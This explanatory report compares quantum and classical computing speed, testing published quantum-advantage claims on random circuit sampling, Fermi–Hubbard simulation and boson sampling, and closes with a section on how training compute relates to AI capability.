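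QLOPS also assumes that every logical qubit is always busy. Kong and colleagues tested the metric on a published design for breaking RSA-2048, a common form of encryption, with superconducting qubits. The design has 1,411 logical qubits at distance 25, one-microsecond rounds and a 10-microsecond delay, which gives 40 million QLOPS. The algorithm needs 6.5 billion Toffoli gates, or about 65 billion logical operations, so at that rate it would take 27 minutes. The published estimate is almost five days, about 270 times longer. Most of the qubits are idle because the design's factories can supply only about one Toffoli gate per logical step. For a neutral-atom design, the same calculation underestimated the time by a factor of 110.

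| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| CLOPS | circuit layers per second, including software delays | accuracy of the results |
| Circuits per second | runs of a one-gate circuit | longer circuits, two-qubit gates, software delays |
| Qubit operations | two-qubit gates before errors take over | time |
| rQOPS | logical qubits × logical clock rate | decoding delay, idle qubits |
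| QLOPS | logical operations per second, including decoding | idle qubits, supply of magic states |

A faster quantum computer is not more capable if it has too few qubits for the problem. Kong and colleagues estimate that neutral atoms could hold 12 logical qubits in 576 physical ones within a few years, but would do only 130 logical operations a second. Superconducting qubits at Willow's current speeds would do about 48,800 a second at the same error rate, but would need 17,484 physical qubits to hold the same 12 logical ones.

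### How fast a quantum computer would multiply

In *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023) calculated how many ordinary multiplications a future quantum computer could do per second. This helps compare gates with FLOPs, because many quantum algorithms have to evaluate ordinary functions.

1. **Choose the machine.** It has 10,000 logical qubits, and each logical gate takes 10 microseconds. That is 10^9 rQOPS, the top of van Dam and colleagues' range.
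2. **Count the gates.** Multiplying two n-bit numbers takes 2n² of the expensive three-qubit gates, one after another. FP16 stores 10 fraction bits, so a multiplication takes 200 gates, or 2 milliseconds.
3. **Count the qubits.** The numbers and working space take 50 logical qubits. A factory needs 5.5 steps to make a magic state, so each multiplier needs 5.5 factories to keep it supplied. Each factory takes up as much space as 77 logical qubits, which brings the total to 473.5.
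4. **Fit multipliers onto the chip.** Dividing 10,000 by 473.5 gives 21 multipliers.
5. **Work out the speed.** Each multiplier does 500 multiplications a second, so 21 of them do 10,500.

Factories take up almost 90% of the space, which is why a machine with a billion reliable operations a second manages so few multiplications.

Hoefler and colleagues used Nvidia's A100 as the classical machine. Its matrix units perform 312 trillion operations a second and its general units perform 78 trillion. Hoefler and colleagues added the two figures, then halved the total to count each multiply-add as one operation instead of two. The result is 195 trillion operations a second, about 1.9 × 10^10 times the quantum machine's speed.

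### When a better algorithm makes up for slow gates

A quantum computer can still win if its algorithm needs far fewer steps. The best-known example is Grover's algorithm, which searches an unordered list. If a classical computer has to evaluate a function N² times to find the right item, Grover's algorithm needs about N evaluations, or calls. This is a quadratic speedup. If each call takes M multiplications, the times in seconds are:

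quantum time = N × M ÷ 10,500

classical time = N² × M ÷ (195 × 10^12)

The two are equal when N = (195 × 10^12) ÷ 10,500, or about 1.9 × 10^10. M cancels out, so the number of calls at the crossover is the same for any function, but the time to reach it grows in proportion to M. With one multiplication per call, the quantum computer takes 1.8 million seconds, or about three weeks. With 100 it takes more than five years. If each call had to run a language model with 8 billion weights on one token, the crossover would come after about 450 million years.

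Even a crossover at three weeks is optimistic, because Grover's algorithm makes its calls one after another. With one multiplication per call, only one of the 21 multipliers would be busy. Splitting the list among all 21 would move the crossover to more than a year.

Larger speedups give very different results. The table applies the same formula to other kinds of speedup, again with the A100 as the classical machine. The last column gives the largest function for which the quantum computer would overtake the A100 within a million seconds.

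| Classical calls, for N quantum calls | Calls at the crossover | Time with one multiplication per call | Most multiplications per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| N² (quadratic) | 1.9 × 10^10 | 20 days | 0.6 |
| N³ (cubic) | 136,000 | 13 seconds | 77,000 |
| N⁴ (quartic) | 2,650 | 0.25 seconds | 4 million |
| 2^N (exponential) | about 40 | 4 milliseconds | 260 million |

Hoefler and colleagues' own limits for the first three rows are lower (0.2, 45,800 and 2.8 million) because they assumed a special-purpose chip that does 550 trillion operations a second. They conclude that a practical advantage needs at least a cubic or quartic speedup, and ideally an exponential one.

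Most of their assumptions favour the quantum computer. They ignore the resources needed for additions and for making ordinary functions run on quantum hardware, and they assume that any logical qubit can interact with any other at full speed. No known error correction scheme allows this without slowing a 10,000-qubit machine by a factor of about 100. They also compare the whole quantum computer with one classical chip, although a data centre has hundreds of thousands of chips.

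The comparison favours the classical chip by assuming that its thousands of arithmetic units can all work on the function at once. If every step had to wait for the one before, the chip would be about 100,000 times slower, and the quantum computer could be faster for functions of several thousand operations. Hoefler and colleagues call this case "extremely unrealistic". All three worked for Microsoft, which is developing quantum computers, so the company had little to gain from their conclusion about quadratic speedups.

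Quantum computers offer an exponential speedup on the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. *Energetics of Fault-Tolerant Spin-Qubit Quantum Computation* (2026) estimates that the quantum version becomes faster at about 57 qubits, where it takes some 1,600 gates and the classical version takes 8 × 10^18 operations. But the classical computer produces the whole transformed signal, about 1.4 × 10^17 numbers, while measuring the qubits gives only 57 bits. The comparison is therefore fair only for tasks that need little information from the result, such as code-breaking.

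### How large is the slowdown?

Published estimates of the speed gap between classical and quantum computers differ by a factor of 10 million because they compare different things. Choi, Moses and Thompson (2023), in *The Quantum Tortoise and the Classical Hare*, assume that a classical computer does a million operations in the time of one quantum operation. *Unveiling Energetic Advantage in Superconducting Cat-Qubits Quantum Computation* (2026) gives ratios of 10 million and 80 million for two kinds of gate, measured against the KAIROS supercomputer. Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap*, give the largest estimate, 10^13, but they compare how much computing a dollar buys.

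| Estimate | Slowdown | Comparison | List size at which Grover's algorithm breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 10^6 | quantum and classical operations | 10^12 |
| *Unveiling Energetic Advantage in Superconducting Cat-Qubits Quantum Computation* | 10^7 to 8 × 10^7 | one gate and one FLOP on a supercomputer | 10^14 to 6 × 10^15 |
| Hoefler and colleagues | 1.9 × 10^10 | 16-bit multiplications on two whole machines | 3 × 10^20 |
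| Gundlach and colleagues | 10^13 | gates and FLOPs for one dollar | 10^26 |

The last column is the square of the slowdown, so a tenfold error in the slowdown becomes a hundredfold error in the problem size. Any forecast of when quantum search will become faster than classical search therefore depends on an accurate estimate of the slowdown.

Gundlach and colleagues' 10^13 is the product of three factors. Gates on superconducting chips are about 10^3 times slower than floating-point operations, error correction slows them by another factor of 10^2, and a dollar buys about 10^8 times as much parallel work on GPUs. They based the last factor on cloud prices of $1.60 a second for IBM's 27-qubit Falcon processor and $2 to $4 an hour for an H100. By their count, a dollar buys about 10^5 error-corrected gates or 10^18 FLOPs.

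These inputs are rough. The estimate uses the H100's sparse FP16 speed, 2,000 teraFLOP/s, which doubles the gap. But it also counts operations on all 27 of Falcon's qubits as if each were a logical qubit, which understates the gap. The smallest useful surface code takes 17 physical qubits, so the chip could hold only one poor-quality logical qubit. The estimate also compares a gate with a FLOP, although a 16-bit multiplication takes 200 resource-intensive gates by Hoefler and colleagues' method. On balance, the gap for today's machines is probably larger than 10^13, but it could shrink quickly if the price of quantum computing fell.

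### Quantum computing for neural networks

Gundlach and colleagues surveyed quantum algorithms that might speed up neural networks and found three obstacles.

**Small speedups.** Multiplying two N by N matrices takes about N³ operations with the standard classical method and about N² with a quantum method that gives only approximate results. The quantum method needs about N times fewer operations, so with a slowdown of 10^13 it would break even on matrices 10^13 numbers wide. The largest Llama 3 model represents each token with about 16,000 numbers. At that width, the quantum computer would be about 600 million times slower for the same money. When Gundlach and colleagues varied their assumptions about future hardware, they almost always found that quantum computers would gain an advantage in matrix multiplication only after 2050.

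Grover's algorithm could in principle search for the best settings for training a model, but it would be worthwhile only for searches of about 10^24 candidates. The largest known search of this kind tried several hundred.

**Loading data.** Many proposed algorithms need quantum random access memory, or QRAM, which would let a quantum computer look up many stored items at once in superposition. Nobody has built a practical version. The best-known design needs a number of gates proportional to the amount of data, and correcting errors in all of them would cancel the speedup. Gundlach and colleagues think building a reliable QRAM may be as hard as building the quantum computer itself, or impossible.

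Without it, the computer has to load data through its gates. Hoefler and colleagues' machine could load at most 1 gigabit a second, one bit per gate, compared with 10,000 gigabits for the A100. Loading the weights of Llama 3 8B once, at 8 bits each, would take 64 seconds on the quantum computer and 6 milliseconds on the A100.

A quantum computer with QRAM might still be useful for large datasets. For example, AI companies group similar items to remove duplicates from training text, and a quantum method can do this grouping in time that grows with the logarithm of the number of items. But at a slowdown of 10^13, the method would need about 5 × 10^14 items to break even, more than 30 times the number of tokens in Llama 3's training text.

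Some quantum algorithms could train neural networks exponentially faster, but only under strict conditions. One requires nearly all the weights to be zero and the adjustments to them during training to be small. Another works for very wide networks, and its conditions have been checked on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. This second algorithm gives the trained network's predictions but not its weights, so nobody could run the trained network on an ordinary chip.

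The forecast is limited because it extrapolates trends in superconducting hardware and covers only algorithms whose running time researchers can calculate. Gundlach and colleagues accept that better algorithms may appear once people have error-corrected machines to test them on.

Quantum computers could still have an advantage on other problems despite this slowdown. Gundlach, Sharkey and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry?*, applied the same slowdown to calculating the energy of molecules, where N measures how finely the calculation describes the electrons. The table gives the first year in which they expect a quantum computer to beat a classical one of similar cost.

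| Operations in the classical method | If the quantum method grows as N³ | If it grows as N² |
|---|---|---|
| N⁴ | after 2050 | 2044 |
| N⁵ | after 2050 | 2038 |
| N⁶ | 2044 | 2036 |
| N⁷ | 2036 | 2034 |
| 4^N | 2032 | 2031 |

The dates depend on hardware continuing to improve at its recent pace and on the quantum computer starting from a good first guess at the answer, which is hard to find for some important molecules.

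### The case for quantum machine learning

The strongest evidence against the sceptics concerns memory rather than speed. *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not need QRAM. The quantum computer receives one item of data at a time, adjusts its qubits slightly and discards the item. At the end, the qubits hold enough information to answer a particular question, such as whether a film review is positive.

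Zhao and colleagues proved that for some tasks, including sorting items into two classes, the number of qubits needed grows only with powers of the logarithm of the problem size. A classical computer with much less memory than the problem size can't do these tasks from the same data. Most claims of a quantum speedup assume that some problem is hard for classical computers, but this proof relies only on quantum mechanics. In simulations with film reviews and genetic data from single cells, fewer than 60 logical qubits matched classical methods that stored 10,000 to a million times as many numbers.

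This answers the objection about loading data, but it does not yet give anyone a reason to buy a quantum computer. A million times 60 is 60 million numbers, or about half a gigabyte in FP64, which a phone can hold. The saving would matter for problems too large for classical memory, but a quantum computer would take a long time to read those. A rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips has about 20 terabytes of memory, enough for 2.5 × 10^12 numbers in FP64. At one 10-microsecond gate per number, a quantum computer would take about 290 days to read that many.

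Zhao and colleagues concede that a classical computer with enough memory may be faster in practice, because its operations are faster. They expect that running many of the quantum steps in parallel could greatly reduce the time, but they have not yet worked out all the resources this would require. The tasks are also simpler than training a neural network, and the comparison used general-purpose classical methods, so methods designed for these datasets might need less memory.

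A second line of work concerns what a model can produce. *Generative quantum advantage for classical and quantum problems* (2025) defines an advantage as learning to generate the desired outputs "substantially better than any classical computer". Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Quantum AI report that researchers have proved and demonstrated such advantages with trainable models. They also warn that the easiest models to train may be the easiest for classical computers to imitate.

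They expect quantum computers to help AI first by supplying training data. A quantum computer could calculate the properties of molecules that are hard to simulate on ordinary computers and hard to measure in a laboratory, and an ordinary neural network could learn from the results. The quantum computer, which is slow, would have to produce only a modest number of valuable examples, and GPUs would do the rest of the arithmetic.

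## Testing claims that a quantum computer beats a supercomputer by years

Researchers who report that a quantum computer beat a supercomputer by years have usually timed only the quantum computer and calculated the supercomputer's time, as with Frontier's 110 years. The least reliable part of the calculation is the number of operations the supercomputer would need. In 2019 Google estimated that Summit, then the world's fastest supercomputer, would take 10,000 years to do a task that its Sycamore chip had done in 200 seconds. The current estimate for a supercomputer doing the same task is about six seconds.

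### Random circuit sampling and its score

Most of these claims concern random circuit sampling. The circuit is a series of cycles. Each cycle applies a randomly chosen gate to every qubit and then links pairs of neighbouring qubits with two-qubit gates. At the end the machine measures all the qubits, and the resulting string of bits is one sample. With 61 qubits there are 2^61, or 2.3 × 10^18, possible strings.

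An error-free quantum computer would produce some strings more often than others, in a pattern that depends on every gate in the circuit. The task is to produce strings with those frequencies. A quantum computer just runs the circuit, while an ordinary computer has to calculate how likely individual strings are.

Researchers score the samples with cross-entropy benchmarking, or XEB:

score = 2^(number of qubits) × average ideal probability of the sampled strings − 1

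Suppose a two-qubit circuit should produce the four possible output strings with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The ideal probability of a perfect machine's strings would average 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.15² + 0.05², or 0.365, which gives a score of 4 × 0.365 − 1 = 0.46. A machine that picked strings at random would average 0.25 and score zero. If a noisy machine scored 0.046, a tenth of the perfect score, its fidelity would be about 0.1. For large random circuits the perfect score is close to 1, so the score is an estimate of the fidelity.

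### Estimating a fidelity that nobody can calculate

Sedrakyan and colleagues, of the quantum software company BlueQubit, ran their circuit on IBM's Nighthawk r2 chip through the ordinary cloud service. The circuit had 61 qubits, 36 cycles and 918 two-qubit gates, and the chip produced a million samples in 19 seconds. Scoring the samples directly would have required the ideal probability of each string, and calculating just one would take the whole Frontier supercomputer about two days. The researchers therefore estimated the fidelity from easier circuits, in two ways.

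The researchers split the qubits into three or four patches by removing the gates between them. Each patch had at most 21 qubits, few enough for an ordinary computer to simulate exactly. Multiplying the patches' fidelities gives an estimate of the whole circuit's fidelity, but it misses errors in the removed gates.

In a mirror test, the researchers ran half the cycles and then the same cycles in reverse, which should return the qubits to their starting string. They used the share of runs that did so to estimate the fidelity without any simulation. Errors in the second half can cancel errors in the first and make the estimate too high, so they randomised the gates to prevent this.

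The two estimates agreed at every depth from 20 to 40 cycles, with the fidelity falling by about 13% per cycle. At 36 cycles the measured fidelity was between 0.0018 and 0.0022, and the fitted curve gave 0.0023. A fidelity of 0.0023 is roughly what would result if 2,300 of the million strings came from a perfect machine and the rest were random.

IBM's *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* (July 2026) called earlier estimates of this kind a "proxy of a proxy". The criticism also fits the later result on IBM's own chip. *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026) adds that XEB tracks fidelity only if the noise is weak, evenly spread and independent from one moment to the next. These objections are fair, but they affect the number of years less than one might expect. The estimated classical work is proportional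 to the fidelity, so a twofold error in the fidelity causes only a twofold error in the years.

Another weakness of the score is that a program can sometimes do fairly well without simulating the whole circuit. It cuts the circuit into two parts, samples each separately and joins the results. Sedrakyan and colleagues tested such cuts on their own circuits, and the best scored 0.00022, a tenth of the chip's score. Some cuts had matched the score of the chip's previous version, which was noisier.

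### From 19 seconds to 110 years

The estimate of the classical work is a product of five numbers:

work = 8 × 10 × samples × fidelity × cost per amplitude

1. **Cost per amplitude.** An amplitude is the number that gives the probability of one string. Software turns the circuit into a network of small grids of numbers and multiplies them together, a step called contraction. The order of multiplication matters enormously. On similar circuits, searches for a good order that lasted only minutes overestimated the cost by a factor of 100 to 100,000. The best order that Sedrakyan and colleagues found takes 6.6 × 10^21 multiply-adds.
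2. **The factor of 8.** These are multiply-adds on complex numbers, which have two parts, and each takes eight ordinary operations.
3. **The factor of 10.** The classical method picks a string at random, calculates its probability and keeps the string more often if it is a likely one. It needs about ten attempts for each string it keeps.
4. **Fidelity.** The classical computer only has to match the noisy chip, so it needs to do only 0.0023 of the work of perfect sampling.
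5. **Samples.** There are a million.

The product is 1.2 × 10^27 operations, which at 20% of Frontier's peak, or 3.4 × 10^17 operations a second, gives the 110 years.

The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the estimate | Time on Frontier |
|---|---|
| None | 110 years |
| Fidelity of 0.0018, the lowest measured | 90 years |
| 49% of peak speed instead of 20% | 46 years |
| 13.8% of peak speed instead of 20% | 160 years |
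| One calculation per sample instead of ten | 11 years |
| Ten million samples instead of one million | 1,100 years |
| A saving as large as the one on Google's 2019 circuit | 5 hours |

The percentages of peak speed come from real simulations. *Certified randomness amplification by dynamically probing remote random quantum states* (Liu, Niroula and colleagues, 2025) reports 13.8% for its own calculations on the Aurora supercomputer and 49% for an earlier experiment on Frontier. The 49% assumes that the whole machine is as efficient as one part of it. *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor* (2025), which describes the earlier experiment, reports that the full machine reached 45%.

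Liu and colleagues warn against comparing the two percentages, and the table shows why. Applying Aurora's 13.8% to Frontier's peak gives 160 years, but Aurora has a higher peak in this kind of arithmetic. It did 3.1 × 10^18 operations in 7.7 seconds, or about 4 × 10^17 a second, which is faster than Sedrakyan and colleagues assumed for Frontier. At that rate, Aurora would need about 95 years. When a measured speed is available, using it is safer than applying a percentage from another machine.

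Each team chooses how many samples to collect. Google used a million in 2019 and again in *Phase transition in Random Circuit Sampling* (2023), and other teams have done the same, but a team that collected ten million could claim 1,100 years without improving anything. The ratio of the supercomputer's time to the quantum computer's is about 190 million here, whatever the number of samples.

Memory limits raise the estimate. The order of multiplication that needs the fewest operations would have to store 2^64 complex numbers at once. That is about 148 exabytes, or some 30,000 times the memory of all Frontier's GPUs. A real run would have to split the job into pieces that fit in memory and repeat some of the work in each. On one published circuit, different memory assumptions changed the estimated amount of computation by up to twelve orders of magnitude. Sedrakyan and colleagues assumed unlimited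 memory, which is the assumption least favourable to their claim. A figure such as Google's 10 septillion years for its Willow chip is hard to interpret without knowing which memory assumption it uses.

The last row is the most important because it accounts for a better method. By the same formula, Frontier would take 14 days to simulate Google's 2019 circuit. The current estimate is six seconds, about 200,000 times shorter, because newer methods reuse work across many strings. Nobody has shown that these methods would save as much on Nighthawk's deeper circuit. If they did, the supercomputer would need five hours, and the chip would still be about 900 times as fast.

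### One chip, two speeds

Nighthawk's run can be turned into a speed in two ways:

- 918 gates × 1 million samples ÷ 19 seconds = 4.8 × 10^7 two-qubit gates per second
- 1.2 × 10^27 operations ÷ 19 seconds = 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP/s "equivalent"

The first figure describes what the chip did. The second, which is a million million million times larger, is the work needed to imitate it with one particular classical method. The chip can't train any AI model, but the second figure, taken literally, would make it about 30,000 times as fast as the two largest AI data centres together, and able to do the arithmetic for training Meta's largest Llama 3 model in 0.6 seconds. In 19 seconds the chip produced 61 million bits, or less than 8 megabytes, nearly all of them noise.

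The equivalent speed also changes with the circuit, as the estimates by Sedrakyan and colleagues for different depths show.

| Cycles | Two-qubit gates | Time on Frontier for a million samples |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 204 | 3.2 microseconds |
| 16 | 408 | 0.3 seconds |
| 20 | 510 | 44 seconds |
| 24 | 612 | 2.2 hours |
| 28 | 714 | 7 days |
| 32 | 816 | 2 years |
| 36 | 918 | 110 years |
| 40 | 1,020 | 100 years |

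At 8 cycles, the classical work is about 10^12 operations. The chip can run roughly 100,000 short circuits a second, so a million samples would take about 10 seconds. The chip's equivalent speed would then be 10^11 FLOP/s, less than a Xiaomi phone's GPU reached when multiplying matrices. On this estimate, Frontier is faster than the chip up to somewhere between 16 and 20 cycles.

The classical time stops growing after 36 cycles. By then a contraction has to handle about as many numbers as there are possible strings, so extra cycles add little work, while each one still lowers the chip's fidelity. The researchers based their claim on 36 cycles because the estimated classical work is greatest there. That is a legitimate choice for a benchmark, but it makes 110 years the best case for the chip rather than a typical one.

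### Google's 10,000 years

Classical methods began to catch up with Google's 2019 result almost at once. The quantum computer had initially appeared to be about 10^9 times faster than classical machines, according to *Verifying quantum supremacy experiments with multiple amplitude tensor network contraction* (2022). *Classical Simulation of Quantum Supremacy Circuits* (2020) estimated that a machine comparable with Summit would need at least about 12 hours for the task if its GPUs ran at full speed. At the time, the software reached about 15% of that speed.

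Going from 10,000 years to six seconds is a speedup of about 50 billion times. Frontier's peak speed is only about eight times Summit's, so nearly all of the speedup comes from better algorithms. At six seconds, Frontier would be about 30 times as fast as Google's chip was.

### IBM's 70 qubits

In July 2026 IBM and the University of Chicago announced a sampling experiment designed to answer the objections about fidelity. They started with a Clifford circuit, which ordinary computers can easily check at any size, and measured its fidelity directly. They then inserted T gates, which make a circuit hard to simulate, only at points where the built-in error checks would still work. The checks flagged errors about as often as before, so the researchers could calculate a minimum fidelity for the hard circuit. They assumed that the T gates add no noise, which is reasonable on this hardware because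 the control software carries them out by adjusting the timing reference for later pulses.

The circuit had 70 qubits, 70 layers of two-qubit gates and 468 T gates. The chip produced 2,051 usable samples in about 16 minutes, with a fidelity of at least 0.284, more than a hundred times that of the Nighthawk run. IBM's press release (2026) called the problem "classically intractable". In UChicago News' *IBM, UChicago demonstrate 'quantum advantage,' outperforming traditional computers with a quantum computer*, IBM's Jay Gambetta said, "We are now firmly in the quantum advantage era."

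Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026) then simulated the circuit in *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*. Because the qubits formed a line with two ends, the simulation could work along the line from one end to the other. This needs at most 2^35 numbers at a time, or about 275 gigabytes, which fits on eight H100s. Following the circuit from the first layer to the last may require storing up to 2^70 numbers. The number of T gates made no difference to the end-to-end method. IBM's search had settled on a calculation whose largest grid was about 256 times bigger, because general-purpose software did not detect the regular pattern in the circuit.

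Manabe and colleagues calculated the ideal probabilities of all 2,051 strings in 37.3 minutes on 256 H100s. That took about 159 GPU-hours, which would cost $300 to $600 at a cloud price of $2 to $4 an hour. Matching the chip's noisy output would need only 583 exact samples, which they project would take 10.6 minutes, less time than the chip took. From the simulation, they also calculated an XEB score of 0.35 for the chip's samples, consistent with the minimum that IBM had calculated. The quantum computer had therefore done what IBM said it did, but classical machines could also do the task.

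IBM then changed the circuit to a ring of 64 qubits, with 73 layers and 314 T gates. Manabe, Gu and Pan co-wrote the revised paper. A ring has no end from which to start the calculation, and Manabe and colleagues estimate that a single output probability now takes about 10^25.9 complex operations. At the speed they measured, 1,024 H100s would need more than a thousand years to compute it. Martiel and colleagues report a fidelity of at least 0.349 and 1,389 samples in 14.5 minutes, after keeping only about one run in 2,600. They expect simulation methods to improve and leave open whether a faster one exists.

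### A lead on a physics problem

The Fermi–Hubbard model is a simplified description of electrons that hop between neighbouring sites and interact when two occupy the same site. A quantum lead here would matter more than one on random circuits because physicists care about the model. The Australian company Q-CTRL simulated a chain of 60 sites on 120 qubits of an IBM processor. The chip took 166 seconds to produce data for 7,260 quantities, which the company claimed was about 3,000 times faster than classical methods.

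| Classical comparison | Hardware | Quantum lead |
|---|---|---|
| Q-CTRL's first estimate | 32 virtual CPUs | 3,000 times |
| Q-CTRL's revised estimate | 32 virtual CPUs | 500 times |
| Rausch and Singh | four Nvidia H200s | 36 times |
| Ouyang and colleagues, measured | one H200 | 20 times |
| Ouyang and colleagues, estimated | up to 120 H200s | none |

The first classical baseline used only the equivalent of part of a single server. In *Pushing the Classical Frontier of 1D Fermi–Hubbard Quench Dynamics*, Rausch and Singh (2026) ran the same general method on GPUs and used symmetries in the problem, which cut the time to about 100 minutes.

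Ouyang, Chi and Chan (2026), in *Fast classical simulation of 'Fast, accurate, high-resolution simulation of large-scale Fermi-Hubbard models'*, went further by calculating only the quantities that Q-CTRL had measured, not the complete quantum state. One H200 GPU took 54 minutes. The work divides into 120 jobs, the longest of which took 161 seconds, so 120 GPUs should finish in that time at a cost of about $30. Nobody has run all 120 at once, but the estimate is sound because the jobs don't need to exchange data. The comparison also favours the quantum computer, because its time of 166 seconds excludes preparation and later processing on ordinary computers. It also excludes the extra runs that Q-CTRL used to correct for errors, which bring the time to 265 seconds.

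In the revised version of *Fast, accurate, high-resolution simulation of large-scale Fermi-Hubbard models* (2026), the Q-CTRL team fairly describes the reply from Rausch and Singh as a "constructive sharpening" of the comparison that confirmed the quantum results were accurate. The team also reports simulating up to 9 units of time, while Ouyang and colleagues reached 8, and for only one of the quantities.

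### 25 microseconds against 10^42 years

The largest ratio comes from a machine that uses light. In 2025 a team led by the University of Science and Technology of China reported that its photonic processor, Jiuzhang 4.0, produces a sample in about 25 microseconds, and that El Capitan would need more than 10^42 years. The task, Gaussian boson sampling, involves sending light through a network of optical paths and recording where photons come out. Researchers chose it, like random circuit sampling, because it is hard to simulate.

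The 25 microseconds is the time to draw one sample, while the 10^42 years is the time a supercomputer would need to build the classical model from which it would then draw samples. The estimate also applies to only one classical method. That method was a reasonable choice because in 2024 Changhun Oh and colleagues had used this type of method to simulate the largest earlier photonic experiments, taking advantage of the photons that such machines lose. The new machine is vastly faster than that method, but the estimate doesn't show how long a method that nobody has invented yet would take.

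### Two readings of the record

Some researchers conclude that quantum computers already have an advantage on narrow tasks. The best support is an experiment that used a supercomputer to check a large share of the actual samples. Liu and colleagues ran random 64-qubit circuits on Quantinuum's Helios, which uses charged atoms as qubits. They picked 11,961 of the 23,651 runs at random, calculated the ideal probabilities of those samples on the supercomputer Aurora and got an XEB score of 0.586, without using patches or mirrors. Aurora would take 7.7 seconds to simulate one circuit exactly, or about 4.5 seconds to match the fidelity of Helios. Helios returned each answer about 30 milliseconds after it received the final instructions, which makes it 151 times as fast as Aurora at the same fidelity. Timed from the start of the circuit, which takes 0.91 seconds, Helios would be only about five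 times as fast.

The smaller figure better measures computing speed, but the larger one is right for the experiment's purpose. Liu and colleagues use the samples as random numbers that a customer can verify, and someone trying to fake them with a supercomputer can't usefully begin until the final instructions arrive. Random circuit sampling therefore has at least one potential use, in cryptography or lotteries.

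The largest experiments also have a margin for error. Sedrakyan and colleagues, who apply the same measure to every machine, estimate that a 98-qubit run on Helios would take Frontier 3 × 10^14 years, and a run on China's Zuchongzhi 3.0 about 2 × 10^8 years. If classical methods improved on both by the factor of 200,000 seen on Google's 2019 circuit, Frontier would still need about 1.5 billion years and 1,000 years, respectively.

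Sceptics object that the classical methods used for comparison keep improving and that the results are hard to verify. In three of the claims above, the original team had compared its chip with a classical method that specialists later improved, reducing the claimed advantage to little or nothing. No proof rules out further improvements. The theoretical argument that sampling is hard for classical computers depends on conjectures, and it concerns how the required computation grows with circuit size, not how much a particular circuit needs.

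Verification gets harder as the claimed lead grows. The Helios result could be checked because Aurora can simulate the circuit in seconds, which also limits the lead to a factor of 151. For Nighthawk the claimed lead is a factor of 190 million, and nobody can calculate the score of the actual samples. IBM describes two other experiments from July 2026 that are also hard to check. Leading classical methods gave conflicting answers, so the researchers argued for the quantum result by showing that different error-reduction methods or different machines agreed. This agreement is evidence, but machines of similar design could share an error.

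On the evidence so far, the first group is probably right that quantum computers lead on some sampling tasks, and the second is right to distrust any particular number of years. Neither view supports a quantum lead on a useful calculation like the one Q-CTRL attempted. Better hardware would strengthen the claims. According to Quantum Frontiers' *What is next in quantum advantage?*, the next step is to run sampling experiments on error-corrected qubits, at close to perfect fidelity. Raising Nighthawk's fidelity from 0.0023 to nearly 1 would multiply the work for a classical computer by more than 400. Error correction would also slow the quantum computer, because error-corrected gates take much longer.

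### Questions to ask of any claim

1. **What is the task, and who wants the answer?** A lead on random circuits doesn't carry over to chemistry, code-breaking or AI.
2. **Did anyone run the classical computation?** If not, find the number of operations, the assumed speed and the assumed memory, and redo the division. A claim that gives only a number of years can't be tested.
3. **What was the classical competitor?** A lead over 32 virtual CPUs can disappear against 120 GPUs that cost $30 to rent for the job.
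4. **Do the two times cover the same work?** Nighthawk's 19 seconds is for the samples alone. The whole experiment, including the tests of fidelity, used about 11 minutes of the chip's time.
5. **Does the ratio depend on a free choice?** The number of samples can multiply the years without changing the ratio, and the number of cycles can change both.
6. **How did the team estimate the fidelity?** A score calculated from the actual samples is the strongest evidence. A minimum derived from a closely related circuit comes next, followed by estimates from smaller or simplified circuits.
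7. **Have outside specialists had the circuit and the data, and for how long?** IBM published both for its 70-qubit experiment, which is how Manabe and colleagues could simulate it. A claim that has survived a year of such attempts deserves more trust than one announced last week, even if the newer one has more zeros.

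## From computing power to AI capability

Developers who use more computing power get better AI models, but the improvement is far smaller than the increase in hardware. Among models released between 2023 and early 2025, those trained with ten times as much compute tended to score about 12 percentage points higher on a test of hard science questions. Developers also need less compute every year to reach the same score, because they keep improving their methods. A newer model may therefore beat an older one that was trained in a data centre ten times as fast.

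### Evidence that compute matters

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how a language model's loss changes with training compute. Loss is a score for how badly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better. It followed a simple curve over a very wide range of sizes:

loss = constant × (training compute)^−0.05

Training with ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a cut of 11%. The next tenfold increase removes 11% of what remains. A company could therefore train a few small models and use them to predict the loss of a large one before paying to train it.

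Developers can also use compute inefficiently. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind compared two models that each took between 5 and 6 × 10^23 operations to train. Gopher has 280 billion weights and learned from 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla has 70 billion weights but learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, and it scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

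Companies have kept buying more compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Five more years at that rate would multiply it by roughly 3,000.

Chinese developers expect to release models more slowly if they lose access to chips. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, in The Business Times, cites unnamed people familiar with Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. They say the company expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas data centres, where it rents Nvidia chips. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, and one of them thinks K4 could slip to the middle of 2027. Another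 Chinese company, Z.ai, may not release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

These are forecasts, and chips are only part of the reason for them. American companies have also slowed both Chinese developers by making it harder for rivals to train on American models' answers, a practice called distillation. In Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the blocks on distillation to hurt post-training, the later stage that refines a model for particular tasks. Chan expects the limits on remote chips to hurt pre-training, the long first run that gives a model its basic abilities.

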